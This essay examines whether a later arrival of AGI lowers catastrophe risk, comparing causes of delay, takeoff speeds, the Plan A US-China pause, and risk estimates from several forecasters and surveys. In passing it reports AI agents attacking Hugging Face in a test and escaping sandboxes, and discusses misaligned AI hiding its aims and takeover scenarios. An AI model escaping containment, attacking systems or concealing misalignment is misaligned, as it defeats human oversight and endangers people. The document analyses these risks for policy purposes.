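In the next version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article on a business blog, takes this to mean that slowing technological progress usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely. But it also quotes a passage from the paper saying that faster growth raises transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. There can then be a safest speed, above which risk increases. The paper doesn't show that AI companies are currently below that speed.

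Most of the hopeful results also depend on governments making sensible choices about safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of a 2019 draft, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. AI companies seem to face similar pressure. Anthropic cited competition when it weakened its promise to pause, even though its revenue was growing extremely fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower progress safer.

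*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which transformative AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risk. The yearly chance of extinction in this scenario is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises as long as the economy grows, and it rises more quickly when growth is faster. Extinction is eventually certain, and slower growth only postpones it.

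## Does the cause of the delay matter?

AI could arrive late because every step of progress is harder than forecasters thought, because companies run short of chips, electricity or money, or because nobody has found one key idea. It could also arrive on time but spread slowly, or governments and companies could deliberately delay it. A ten-year delay could be followed by a slower takeoff or a much faster one, depending on the cause.

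| Cause of lateness | Takeoff | Warning | Preparation during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step is harder than expected | Probably slower | Good, because weaker versions come first | Useful, because researchers can study those versions |
| Chips, power or money run short | Somewhat slower while the shortage lasts | Good, because data centres are hard to hide | Useful, though safety researchers may be short of chips too |
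| One key idea is missing | Possibly much faster | Poor | Much of it may suit the wrong kind of AI |
| AI exists but spreads slowly | Little effect inside AI companies | Good for harm to customers, poor for accidents in the laboratory | Useful for those adopting AI |
| Governments or companies slow it on purpose | Slower while the slowdown holds, possibly faster if it collapses | Good if inspectors can see the research | Potentially the best, because people plan how to use the time |

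### Hard steps and missing ideas

Suppose AGI is ten steps of progress away and superintelligence is five steps beyond that. If each step takes six months, AGI arrives in five years. If AI then does research five times as fast as people did, the takeoff from AGI to superintelligence lasts another six months. If every step takes three times as long, AGI arrives in 15 years and takeoff lasts 18 months, so the same difficulty that delays AGI also slows takeoff.

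A delay caused by a missing idea, by contrast, could shorten the takeoff. Suppose the steps are as quick as people first hoped, but the last one before AGI needs an idea that takes researchers an extra ten years to find. AGI again arrives in 15 years. Chips keep improving in the meantime, and on Epoch AI's recent trend a dollar would then buy about 54 times as much computing power. Kokotajlo guessed in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast. On that basis, 54 times as much would make it nearly seven times as fast, and the six-month takeoff would take four weeks.

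AGI is ten years late in both examples, but takeoff is about 20 times as fast when the delay comes from a missing idea as when it comes from hard steps. Companies need better chips to make progress through hard steps, whereas a missing idea creates a compute overhang because the better chips are already available when someone finds the idea.

People would also get much less warning if the delay came from a missing idea, because AI might hardly improve for a decade and then improve very fast. Governments would probably find the slow progress reassuring. If the delay comes from hard steps instead, people will live for years with AI that is nearly as good as AGI, and researchers can test safety methods on it.

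Both patterns have exceptions. The steps after AGI could be easy even if the earlier ones were hard. A new idea can also take years to develop. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and ChatGPT came out more than five years later. Better chips would have shortened that gap, but engineers would still have needed time to learn what the design could do.

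Outsiders cannot easily tell which kind of delay is under way. In August 2026 Clark warned in a newsletter heading that the singularity could be delayed, after Kapoor and others found that AI was still poor at proposing original research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the finding meant little because *AI 2027* had not predicted this ability before mid-2027. By October Clark had moved his forecast earlier, though the test that helped persuade him did not show that AI could choose which problems to work on.

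### Do late arrivals go with slow takeoffs?

In 2023 Davidson published a model of takeoff based on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by improvements in the methods that use it. According to Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Alexander compared this to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but steeply.

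In a model like this, the length of takeoff depends on how much more effective compute AI needs and how fast companies can supply it. Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all jobs as to do 20 percent of them. Takeoff then lasts about three years if effective compute grows 20-fold a year, and nearly six if it grows fivefold. Anything that permanently slows this growth therefore makes AGI later and takeoff slower.

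But the same reasoning can link a late arrival to a fast takeoff. Suppose AGI needs 12 more years of research at the human pace, and AI doubles that pace once it becomes useful. If AI becomes useful with eight years of work left, AGI arrives in eight years, after a four-year takeoff. If AI becomes useful with only two years of work left, AGI arrives in 11 years, after a one-year takeoff. AI starts helping later in the second case, which both delays AGI and shortens takeoff.

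In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, later arrival goes with a slower takeoff. *AI 2027* puts about nine months between the superhuman programmer and superintelligence. Newspapers reported later dates from the group's December 2025 model, with one to four years between autonomous programming and superintelligence. Two forecasts from different models are weak evidence that later arrivals go with slower takeoffs in general, so a delay alone isn't enough reason to count on a slow takeoff.

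### Too few chips

A shortage of computing power slows takeoff only to the extent that takeoff depends on getting more chips. If AGI needs a certain number of chips, companies will build it when they have that many, whether in 2030 or 2040, and they can then run the same number of AI researchers in either year.

The shortage has a bigger effect if better methods let companies reach AGI with fewer chips than planned. Kokotajlo guesses that research would be about a third as fast with a tenth of the computing power, so a one-year takeoff would take three years.

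People could at least see the end of such a shortage coming, because power stations and chip factories take years to build and satellites can photograph them. In an 80,000 Hours interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to each other. The end of a funding shortage would be harder to predict, because investors could abandon AI after a market crash and return two years later, when the chips they needed would be cheaper. In the meantime, AI companies short of cash might cut their safety teams first.

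### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, both Princeton computer scientists, make the strongest case that slowness itself lowers the risk. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world. They argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, and that people change how they work much more slowly than researchers improve the technology.

Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's website, describes how AI comes into use. Researchers first invent a method, such as the language model, and companies then turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. A few individuals start using the product, perhaps to make simple apps. Much later, organisations and laws adapt to it.

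The pair's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives examples of how slow the later stages can be. Nearly a year after companies first released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using them. Air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical work to lag decades behind what AI can do.

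If this is right, a long delay between capability and use is a large part of what keeps people safe. A hospital that won't let AI prescribe drugs on its own gives doctors time to find its mistakes. Regulators, insurers and courts also get chances to stop dangerous uses. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to worry less about how fast AI improves and more about how people deploy it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if its abilities keep improving quickly, so their argument gives no support to people who take comfort from missed forecasts. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, since neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough would settle whether they are right.

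Slow adoption alone also can't rule out an AI takeover. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* treats the economy and safety as largely separate subjects, and says someone could accept one half of the argument without the other. On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. They also think superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how it is defined.

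In his reply to the original essay, Alexander was surprised that it barely mentioned self-improving AI, which he considered central to the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that an AI could not get past the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems just by improving its own design.

Kokotajlo has since given a better reply, telling Rodriguez and Cox that it would be much safer if AI companies automated everyone else's jobs first and their own last, but that they are doing the opposite. The order matters because an AI company using a new model in its own laboratory faces few of the obstacles that slow adoption in hospitals and airlines. It has no customers to persuade, needs no regulator's approval, and has staff who are keen to try the model.

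The figures for 2026 suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly right about the wider economy. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that rate, the share would take more than four years to reach half. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were using AI agents at scale, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent.

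Adoption has been much faster inside AI companies, and METR's findings suggest it is already speeding up Anthropic's progress. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does little to delay takeoff.

The behaviour of AI agents is a bigger problem for the theory. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that risks are realised when people deploy AI, "not when it is developed." But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them. One could count letting agents run code with a route to the internet as deployment, but then deployment happens as soon as a company tests a model, and the decades of caution in hospitals and airlines come too late to help.

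Control has also turned out to be harder than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed. OpenAI tightened its security after the attack, and agents still got out of their sandboxes in September. Nobody died, and OpenAI found and fixed the faults, which is roughly how people have made other technologies safer. That method is still good for accidents that people survive and notice, but Kokotajlo worries about an AI that hides its aims until nobody can stop it.

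Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they say that AI's social effects are hard to predict. They think Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has conceded. So a slow spread helps partly because nobody can prepare for every effect in advance. It helps least against dangers that don't depend on AI being widely used.

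### Ten years on purpose

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for a deliberate delay. It recommends, rather than forecasts, Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

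Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would find about 98.5 percent of the world's existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors could see what the other was doing. Chip factories would send new chips only to those data centres. Companies would have to publish how they trained their models. The deal wouldn't require trust, since neither side could train a dangerous model on those chips without the other noticing.

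The two countries would then gradually raise a shared limit on AI's abilities. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as good as the best human experts and set huge numbers of copies to work on alignment. The copies might not be aligned, so they would work in guarded data centres, watched by people and by AI from other companies. The two countries would allow superintelligence only when everyone was confident that the research had succeeded. By then, most people would have lost their jobs and would live on a share of AI's profits, so life would still change extremely fast during the slowdown.

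Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a few months would not be enough, because a misaligned AI might hide its misalignment, so researchers could not simply test for it and fix it. Companies would probably have to stop several times, and might have to redo some training with a different design. If people did all the research themselves, he doubts that even a decade would be enough. He is more hopeful about a decade in which a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, do most of the work.

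Astral Codex Ten also explains why the plan doesn't aim for a fifty-year pause. The deal might collapse, as the Iran nuclear agreement did after barely two years. A country that had hidden the missing 1.5 percent of chips could use them to build a dangerous AI in a little over a decade. Better hardware would eventually let a university train one. If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, though, the plan would allow the pause to continue.

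A deal with China matters because America leads by only a few months, so without one it could not slow down for nearly as long and still stay ahead. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret leaving serious domestic regulation until after the deal. He now thinks China would be more likely to agree if America had already imposed similar rules on its own companies.

### What could go wrong with Plan A

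In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson, now at Forethought, raised the objection most relevant to delay. Plan A's deal would hold back software while the world's stock of computing power grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, takeoff would be much faster than without the delay. Plan A could therefore turn a deliberate delay into something like the missing-idea case.

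How much faster takeoff would be depends on how much extra computing power speeds it up, which nobody knows well. Davidson cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the computing power makes takeoff five times as fast. At that rate, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks if it started in 2033 and less than a day if it started in 2040. With Kokotajlo's lower guess of three times as fast, it would take about six weeks starting in 2033 and four or five days starting in 2040.

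The plan includes a safeguard called mutually assured compute destruction. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could quickly destroy the other's if the deal failed. The data centres would also have remote kill switches.

Davidson doubts that leaders would destroy the data centres of a country that cheated on an agreement to limit AI. Fear of retaliation stops countries from launching nuclear weapons, but here it might stop them from punishing a cheat, since they could lose their own data centres. The punishing country would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, and by the 2030s the two countries could be destroying most of their economies. Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, because governments could always add chips later but would find it very hard to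 give them up. His main reservations are that software leaks more easily than hardware and that models with fewer chips might have to reason in ways people can't read.

Whether this objection defeats the plan depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Forethought points out that if AI were already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster takeoff could hardly raise the risk. But if the risk were 10 percent and takeoff would otherwise have been slow, a broken deal could raise that risk a lot. Davidson is still sympathetic to the plan overall.

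The deal would also offer little protection if someone found a much more efficient way to build AI. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that Plan A's open research would help it spread. Another reader replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. If that is right, Plan A fits the situation fairly well, but it would be much less useful if a single brilliant idea is all that's missing for AGI.

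Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects many other criticisms. Soares thinks that people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead, though the attempt might convince leaders to shut development down. Naam calls the plan's well-intentioned controls on chips and research "profoundly authoritarian". Others doubt that China would accept a deal that kept America ahead. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

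Maxwell Tabarrok asked what anyone could have learned about making Anthropic's Mythos model safe if companies had paused AI in 2023. That is a good question about any early delay. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, replied that the plan doesn't involve stopping early. Companies would first build AI as capable as top experts and then pause, when they would have something worth studying and plenty of help studying it.

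In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for much less in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for an extra year or two. He proposed gaining that time through outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. A year or two is more than the few months that America could spare alone, but Kokotajlo thinks solving alignment will probably take longer than a year even when AI does much of the work.

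### Planned and unplanned delays

Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare. Neither Plan A nor Amodei's proposal is evidence that an unplanned delay would be as good as a planned one of the same length.

The cause of a delay matters partly because governments that delay AI on purpose already take the danger seriously. Suppose careless governments face a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Careful ones would cut it to 12 percent through inspections and safety rules even without a delay, and ten more years of research would bring it down to 8 percent. Anyone who compared careful governments that delayed AI with careless ones that didn't would think the delay lowered the risk by 12 percentage points, when it lowered it by only four. If a chip shortage delayed AI by ten years under careless governments, they would get none of the benefit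 of the rules, and they might miss the four-point reduction too if nobody paid for the research.

The extra years would also come at a different stage than in Plan A, which puts most of its decade when AI can already do expert research under human control. If AI is late because the steps are hard or an idea is missing, most of the extra years come before such AI exists. Researchers would then do the work largely by themselves, and Kokotajlo doubts that a decade of that would be enough.

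Even a planned delay would not guarantee safety. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that America makes only good choices in the scenario because its writers decided it would. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent.

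## How large is the effect, according to forecasters and models?

Hardly anyone has tried to estimate how the risk of catastrophe depends on the year AI arrives. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked for such estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 and knew of no earlier survey that had done so. Most of the available figures are one or two people's guesses. They range from a small effect to a huge one, largely because they describe different kinds of delay.

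### Lifland's forecast

Lifland put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50 percent overall, and gave a separate figure for each period in which AGI might arrive. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Risk given arrival | Share of eventual risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8 |
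| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4 |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5 |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1 |

The last column adds up to 50.45 percent, which Lifland noted was consistent with his original guess. If AGI arrives in 2040–2060 instead of 2025–2030, the risk falls from 60 percent to 50 percent. A delay of about 22 years, measured between the midpoints of the two periods, lowers the risk by a sixth.

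He reached these figures by thinking about how things might go well. In 10 percent of futures, alignment is easy enough that ordinary precautions work. In another 20 percent, researchers solve it through hard technical work, probably with weaker AI helping to align stronger AI. In a further 20 percent, they also need governments and companies to slow down, to give them plenty of time with systems that are useful to study but not yet too dangerous.

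Lifland thought the date hardly mattered in the first case. He thought it probably mattered most in the second, although a later AGI might leave researchers less time to work with powerful systems. In the third, he was unsure whether a delay would help. By then the leading companies might not care about alignment, but people would probably have seen more frightening accidents. He translated these intuitions into numbers "very roughly", which is presumably why the risk falls in steps of five.

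A reader asked whether he was assuming that any misaligned AGI would cause a catastrophe. He said no, he thought people would very likely have to solve alignment eventually, but the first misaligned AGI might be too weak to do that much damage. Only one other person answered his question, with a link to an app for calculating the chance of extinction.

Lifland's table also implies how much someone should change their risk estimate if AGI hasn't arrived by a given date. If 2030 comes without AGI, the first two rows drop out. The other three contribute 45 points of risk and cover 91 percent of the probability, so the eventual risk is 45 / 91, or 49.5 percent. If 2040 also passes without AGI, the risk is 47 percent. Someone who accepted all of Lifland's figures in 2022 would therefore lower their estimate by about three and a half points if AGI had not arrived by 2040.

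Lifland has since moved his dates earlier. In 2022 he gave AGI an 8 percent chance of arriving between 2025 and 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and warn that companies are not on track to align it. But even if all the probability in the 2022 table moved into 2025–2030, the eventual risk would rise only from 50 percent to 60 percent. The risk in that table depends much less on when AGI arrives than on whatever makes it so dangerous in every period.

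Lifland and colleagues still call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the most advanced AI development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Such a pause would come when AI was already close to the dangerous level, and people would have chosen it because they were worried. The 2022 table, by contrast, covers every way AGI might be late.

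### Ten years of lead time

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover under deliberate delays. He describes five plans, from A to E, with progressively less political will and less lead time for safety work. He puts the risk at 7 percent under Plan A, where strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff, and at 75 percent under Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort on safety.

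This range is far bigger than Lifland's, but much of the difference might remain if both plans had the same amount of time, because the governments in Plan A care a great deal about safety and those in Plan E do not. We therefore can't divide the 68 points by ten and conclude that each year of delay removes nearly seven.

Lead time is also different from a later arrival date. It is the time careful developers can spend on safety after they build very powerful AI, before they go further or someone less careful overtakes them. If AGI arrives in 2045 and the leading company is two months ahead of its rivals, it has two months to spend on safety, the same as it would have had with that lead in 2030. If AGI instead arrives in 2030 and governments agree to spend ten years making it safe before anyone builds superintelligence, superintelligence comes in 2040. That is at least five years sooner than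 in the first case, but researchers have had sixty times as long to work on making AGI safe.

Greenblatt's estimates therefore give little reason for reassurance if the only evidence is that AI is behind schedule, because a late AGI could still arrive under Plan E. Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, where political will is limited and much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

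The figure for Plan A is uncertain even among people who like the idea. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under the AI Futures Project's similar plan, also called Plan A. That is about twice Greenblatt's figure for takeover.

### Bostrom's operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how long people alive today should want to wait for safer AI. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. The patient can wait for a better surgeon but may die first. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure most of the diseases that kill them.

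He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. The limit depends heavily on how much medicine improves. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

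In the next version, people can wait. Safety work removes a fixed proportion *s* of the remaining risk each year, so if the risk starts at *P*<sub>0</sub>, then after *t* years it is:

*P*(*t*) = *P*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − *s*)<sup>*t*</sup>

Meanwhile people keep dying at a rate of *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40 a year, which drops to *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. Setting the gain from waiting a little longer equal to the cost gives a simple rule. People live longest on average if they launch as soon as the risk is no higher than:

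*P*\* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*), where *k* = −ln(1 − *s*)

If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, *k* is about 0.105 and *P*\* is 18.6 percent. At that level of risk, one more year of work would lower the risk by nearly 2 percentage points. But about 2.5 percent of people would die during the year, and roughly four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the loss from waiting would about equal the gain.

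The rule reproduces the row for 10 percent progress in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last two columns come from a more cautious version of the model. In that version, among other changes, people discount the future by 3 percent a year and value an extra decade of life less if they already expect to live for centuries.

| Risk if launched now | Best wait | Risk at launch | Best wait, cautious version | Risk at launch, cautious version |
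|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 5% | None | 5% |
| 20% | 8 months | 18.6% | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 18.6% | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 18.6% | 12.5 years | 21.4% |
| 99% | 15.9 years | 18.6% | 14.4 years | 21.6% |

A person who thinks a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk should wait 9.4 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to 18.6 percent. Someone who puts that initial risk at 99 percent should wait only six and a half years longer.

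The rate of safety progress has a less obvious effect. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the longest waits come from middling rates:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch once risk is no higher than | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1 year |

One person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. If safety work progresses very slowly, a year's delay makes the launch hardly any safer, so people who only want to live longer might as well accept the risk at once. If progress is very fast, the work is soon finished and a long wait is unnecessary. Long waits make sense only when progress is between these extremes and, in this simple version, the risk is high at the start.

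### Whose interests count

Bostrom's rule maximises the life expectancy of people now alive, which can lead to a very different wait from minimising the risk of catastrophe. The earlier calculation about waiting used the same starting risk of 50 percent and the same rate of progress, but minimised the total chance of catastrophe, and waiting was worthwhile for about 37 years. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch AI is after 9.4 years, when launching it would still have nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

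Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But a reader who saw only the recommended waits could easily mistake them for advice on how to avoid extinction.

One reader objected to the model on moral grounds. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, the first version of the model implies that it would be worth killing 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, which most people would consider monstrous. The reader added that anyone who cares about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble is even worse, because if it fails there are no survivors to rebuild.

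Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when the risk would be acceptable. It leaves out fairness, for example, and any moral difference between killing people on purpose and allowing a technology to develop when the expected number of deaths is the same. This is a good defence of the arithmetic, but it also means that the 97 percent and 18.6 percent figures don't show that such a risk is worth taking.

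The same reader wondered whether following the model would mean waiting forever, since rerunning it a year later might again give a wait of three more years. In the simple version this can't happen as long as safety work continues, because the rule is to launch when risk reaches a certain level, and each year brings it closer.

### A pause before or after AGI

The later versions of Bostrom's model are more useful for judging late arrival because they separate the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and fully deploying it. Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the real system and get help from it, then slow down as easy improvements run out.

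In one of his scenarios, safety work removes the remaining risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI exists, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that. A starting risk of 20 percent falls to about 10.5 percent in the first 1.3 years, but only to about 8 percent over the next five. The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years.

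Another scenario adds five years before AGI, during which safety work removes 5 percent of the risk a year. Risk falls by about 23 percent over those five years, compared with about 48 percent in the 1.3 years after AGI. If the starting risk is 20 percent and people can choose both dates, the best policy in the model is to develop AGI immediately and keep the 1.3-year pause. Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

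*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes these rates rather than measuring them, so its scenarios are not evidence that the burst of progress will happen. If it does happen, a late AGI mostly gives researchers extra years when they are least productive. A late arrival also doesn't guarantee that anyone will pause afterwards.

Tests can make a pause more valuable because developers can adjust its length to the results, which a fixed delay doesn't allow. In another version, nobody knows at first how dangerous the AGI is, and researchers test it each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. With the same rates of progress after AGI as in the first scenario, the best policy waits an average of 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1 percent, and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent. But the policy is only useful if a company that gets bad results is willing to hold back its product for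 several more years.

### Safer but not always better

Forethought has compared three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It thinks an AI takeover is probably less likely at the later dates, because the world will have done more safety research and learned more in general, and will probably face a slower takeoff. It gives no figure for this. But Mia and Will, who wrote the comparison, did estimate how good the future would be for each date if AI did not take over.

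They asked what would have to go right over roughly the next century for humanity to reach something close to the best possible future. First, people would have to avoid an extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources. Second, people would have to avoid other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics and great-power war. Third, enough people with good values would need to have influence. Fourth, people would have to avoid corrupting those values or locking them in too early, and different groups would have to be able to cooperate. The probability of each condition assumes that the earlier ones have been met, so multiplying all four probabilities gives the overall value.

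| Probability | Author | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | Mia | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| | Will | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | Mia | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| | Will | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values have influence | Mia | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| | Will | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or cooperation | Mia | 50% | 55% | 40% |
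| | Will | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Overall value** | Mia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| | Will | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(Mia's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, but this doesn't change the order.)

Mia and Will both rate 2035 highest. Mia rates it 29 percent better than 2027, and Will 54 percent better. Mia's published figure for 2035 is almost twice the one for 2045, and Will's is 58 percent higher.

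Mia's reasoning about the concentration of power shows why the middle date comes out best. She thinks that if the United States wins the race decisively, the chance that a small group there seizes power falls from 22 percent in 2027 to 10 percent in 2035 and 7 percent in 2045, as takeoff slows and people prepare. But she also thinks China's chance of winning decisively rises from 10 percent to 30 percent and then 50 percent, and that about half of those cases would end with a tiny group in control. The risk from a Chinese win grows as much after 2035 as before it, but most of the fall in the American risk comes before 2035, so the combined risk is lowest around then.

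Mia and Will acknowledge that these are rough guesses. Mia calls several of her numbers "illegible guesses", meaning that she couldn't spell out how she got them, and Will says he is particularly unconfident about his figures for reflection and cooperation. They initially thought later dates would be best, and changed their minds mainly because of China. They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put 2027 first. Their estimates also differ by a factor of about three to five at every date, mostly because Will has a much stricter standard for what counts as good enough values.

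If the estimates are roughly right, a delay from 2035 to 2045 could reduce the danger from AI and still leave humanity worse off. Even if the extra decade eliminated the risk of an AI takeover, 2045 would be the better date only if the takeover risk in 2035 was above 48 percent, based on Mia's published figures. The threshold is 37 percent based on Will's.

Whether this is a higher risk of catastrophe depends on the definition of catastrophe. If fewer than 20 people took permanent control of the world, many people would say that humanity had lost most of its prospects, even though the AI had done exactly what its owners wanted. Forethought's analysis weakly supports welcoming a later arrival for those who worry only about AI escaping human control. For those who also worry about permanent dictatorship, it supports a delay until the mid-2030s more clearly than a delay until the mid-2040s.

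### What AI researchers want

The research project AI Impacts asked people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. According to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*, about 35 percent of respondents in 2023 preferred slower progress, 27 percent the current pace and 38 percent faster progress. "Somewhat slower" was the most popular single answer, at 29.9 percent, but 15.6 percent chose "much faster" and only 4.8 percent "much slower".

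This shows that AI researchers did not agree in 2023 that slower progress would be better. It is weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because researchers could have chosen faster progress for the sake of new medicines, as Bostrom's patient would, and still thought it more dangerous.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces a newer edition of the survey, which gives some indirect evidence. It collected answers in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 edition. Over the same period, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 5 percent to 10 percent.

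That is what one would expect if researchers thought earlier AI was more dangerous. But a five-year shift could hardly double the risk on any of the estimates above, so something else probably raised their concern too, such as the behaviour of the models released between the surveys. The two editions also used different samples, and only about 10 percent of the people invited to the newer one responded. A better test would be whether, within a single edition, the people who expect AI soonest also give the highest risk.

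Researchers may have become more supportive of slowing AI development since 2023. Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in October 2026, and almost 40 percent wanted the development of the most advanced AI to slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. These questions are about what people should do, so the answers are not directly comparable with those from 2023, and 103 people is a small sample.

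More than half of the researchers in the Cybernews survey also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. If they are right and the breakthrough is slow to come, AGI would be late because of a missing idea, and that kind of delay could end in a very fast takeoff.

### Comparing the estimates

Only Lifland and McAleese estimate how much the risk falls when AI simply arrives later. McAleese guesses that it falls by about one percentage point a year. In Lifland's table, the risk falls by about 0.44 points a year between arrival in 2025–2030 and arrival in 2040–2060. A 15-year delay would therefore lower the risk by 6 to 7 points on Lifland's figures and by about 15 on McAleese's. Both start at 50 percent or higher, so even the larger reduction would leave a risk of about one in three.

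Greenblatt's 68 points measure the combined effect of political will and lead time, and Bostrom's model takes the rate of safety progress as an input, so neither can be used to check Lifland's figure. Lifland's fall from 60 percent to 50 percent in 22.5 years removes about 0.8 percent of the remaining risk each year. With that rate as an input, Bostrom's model implies that people who cared only about their own life expectancy would launch at any risk below about 73 percent, so they would launch at once at 60 percent.

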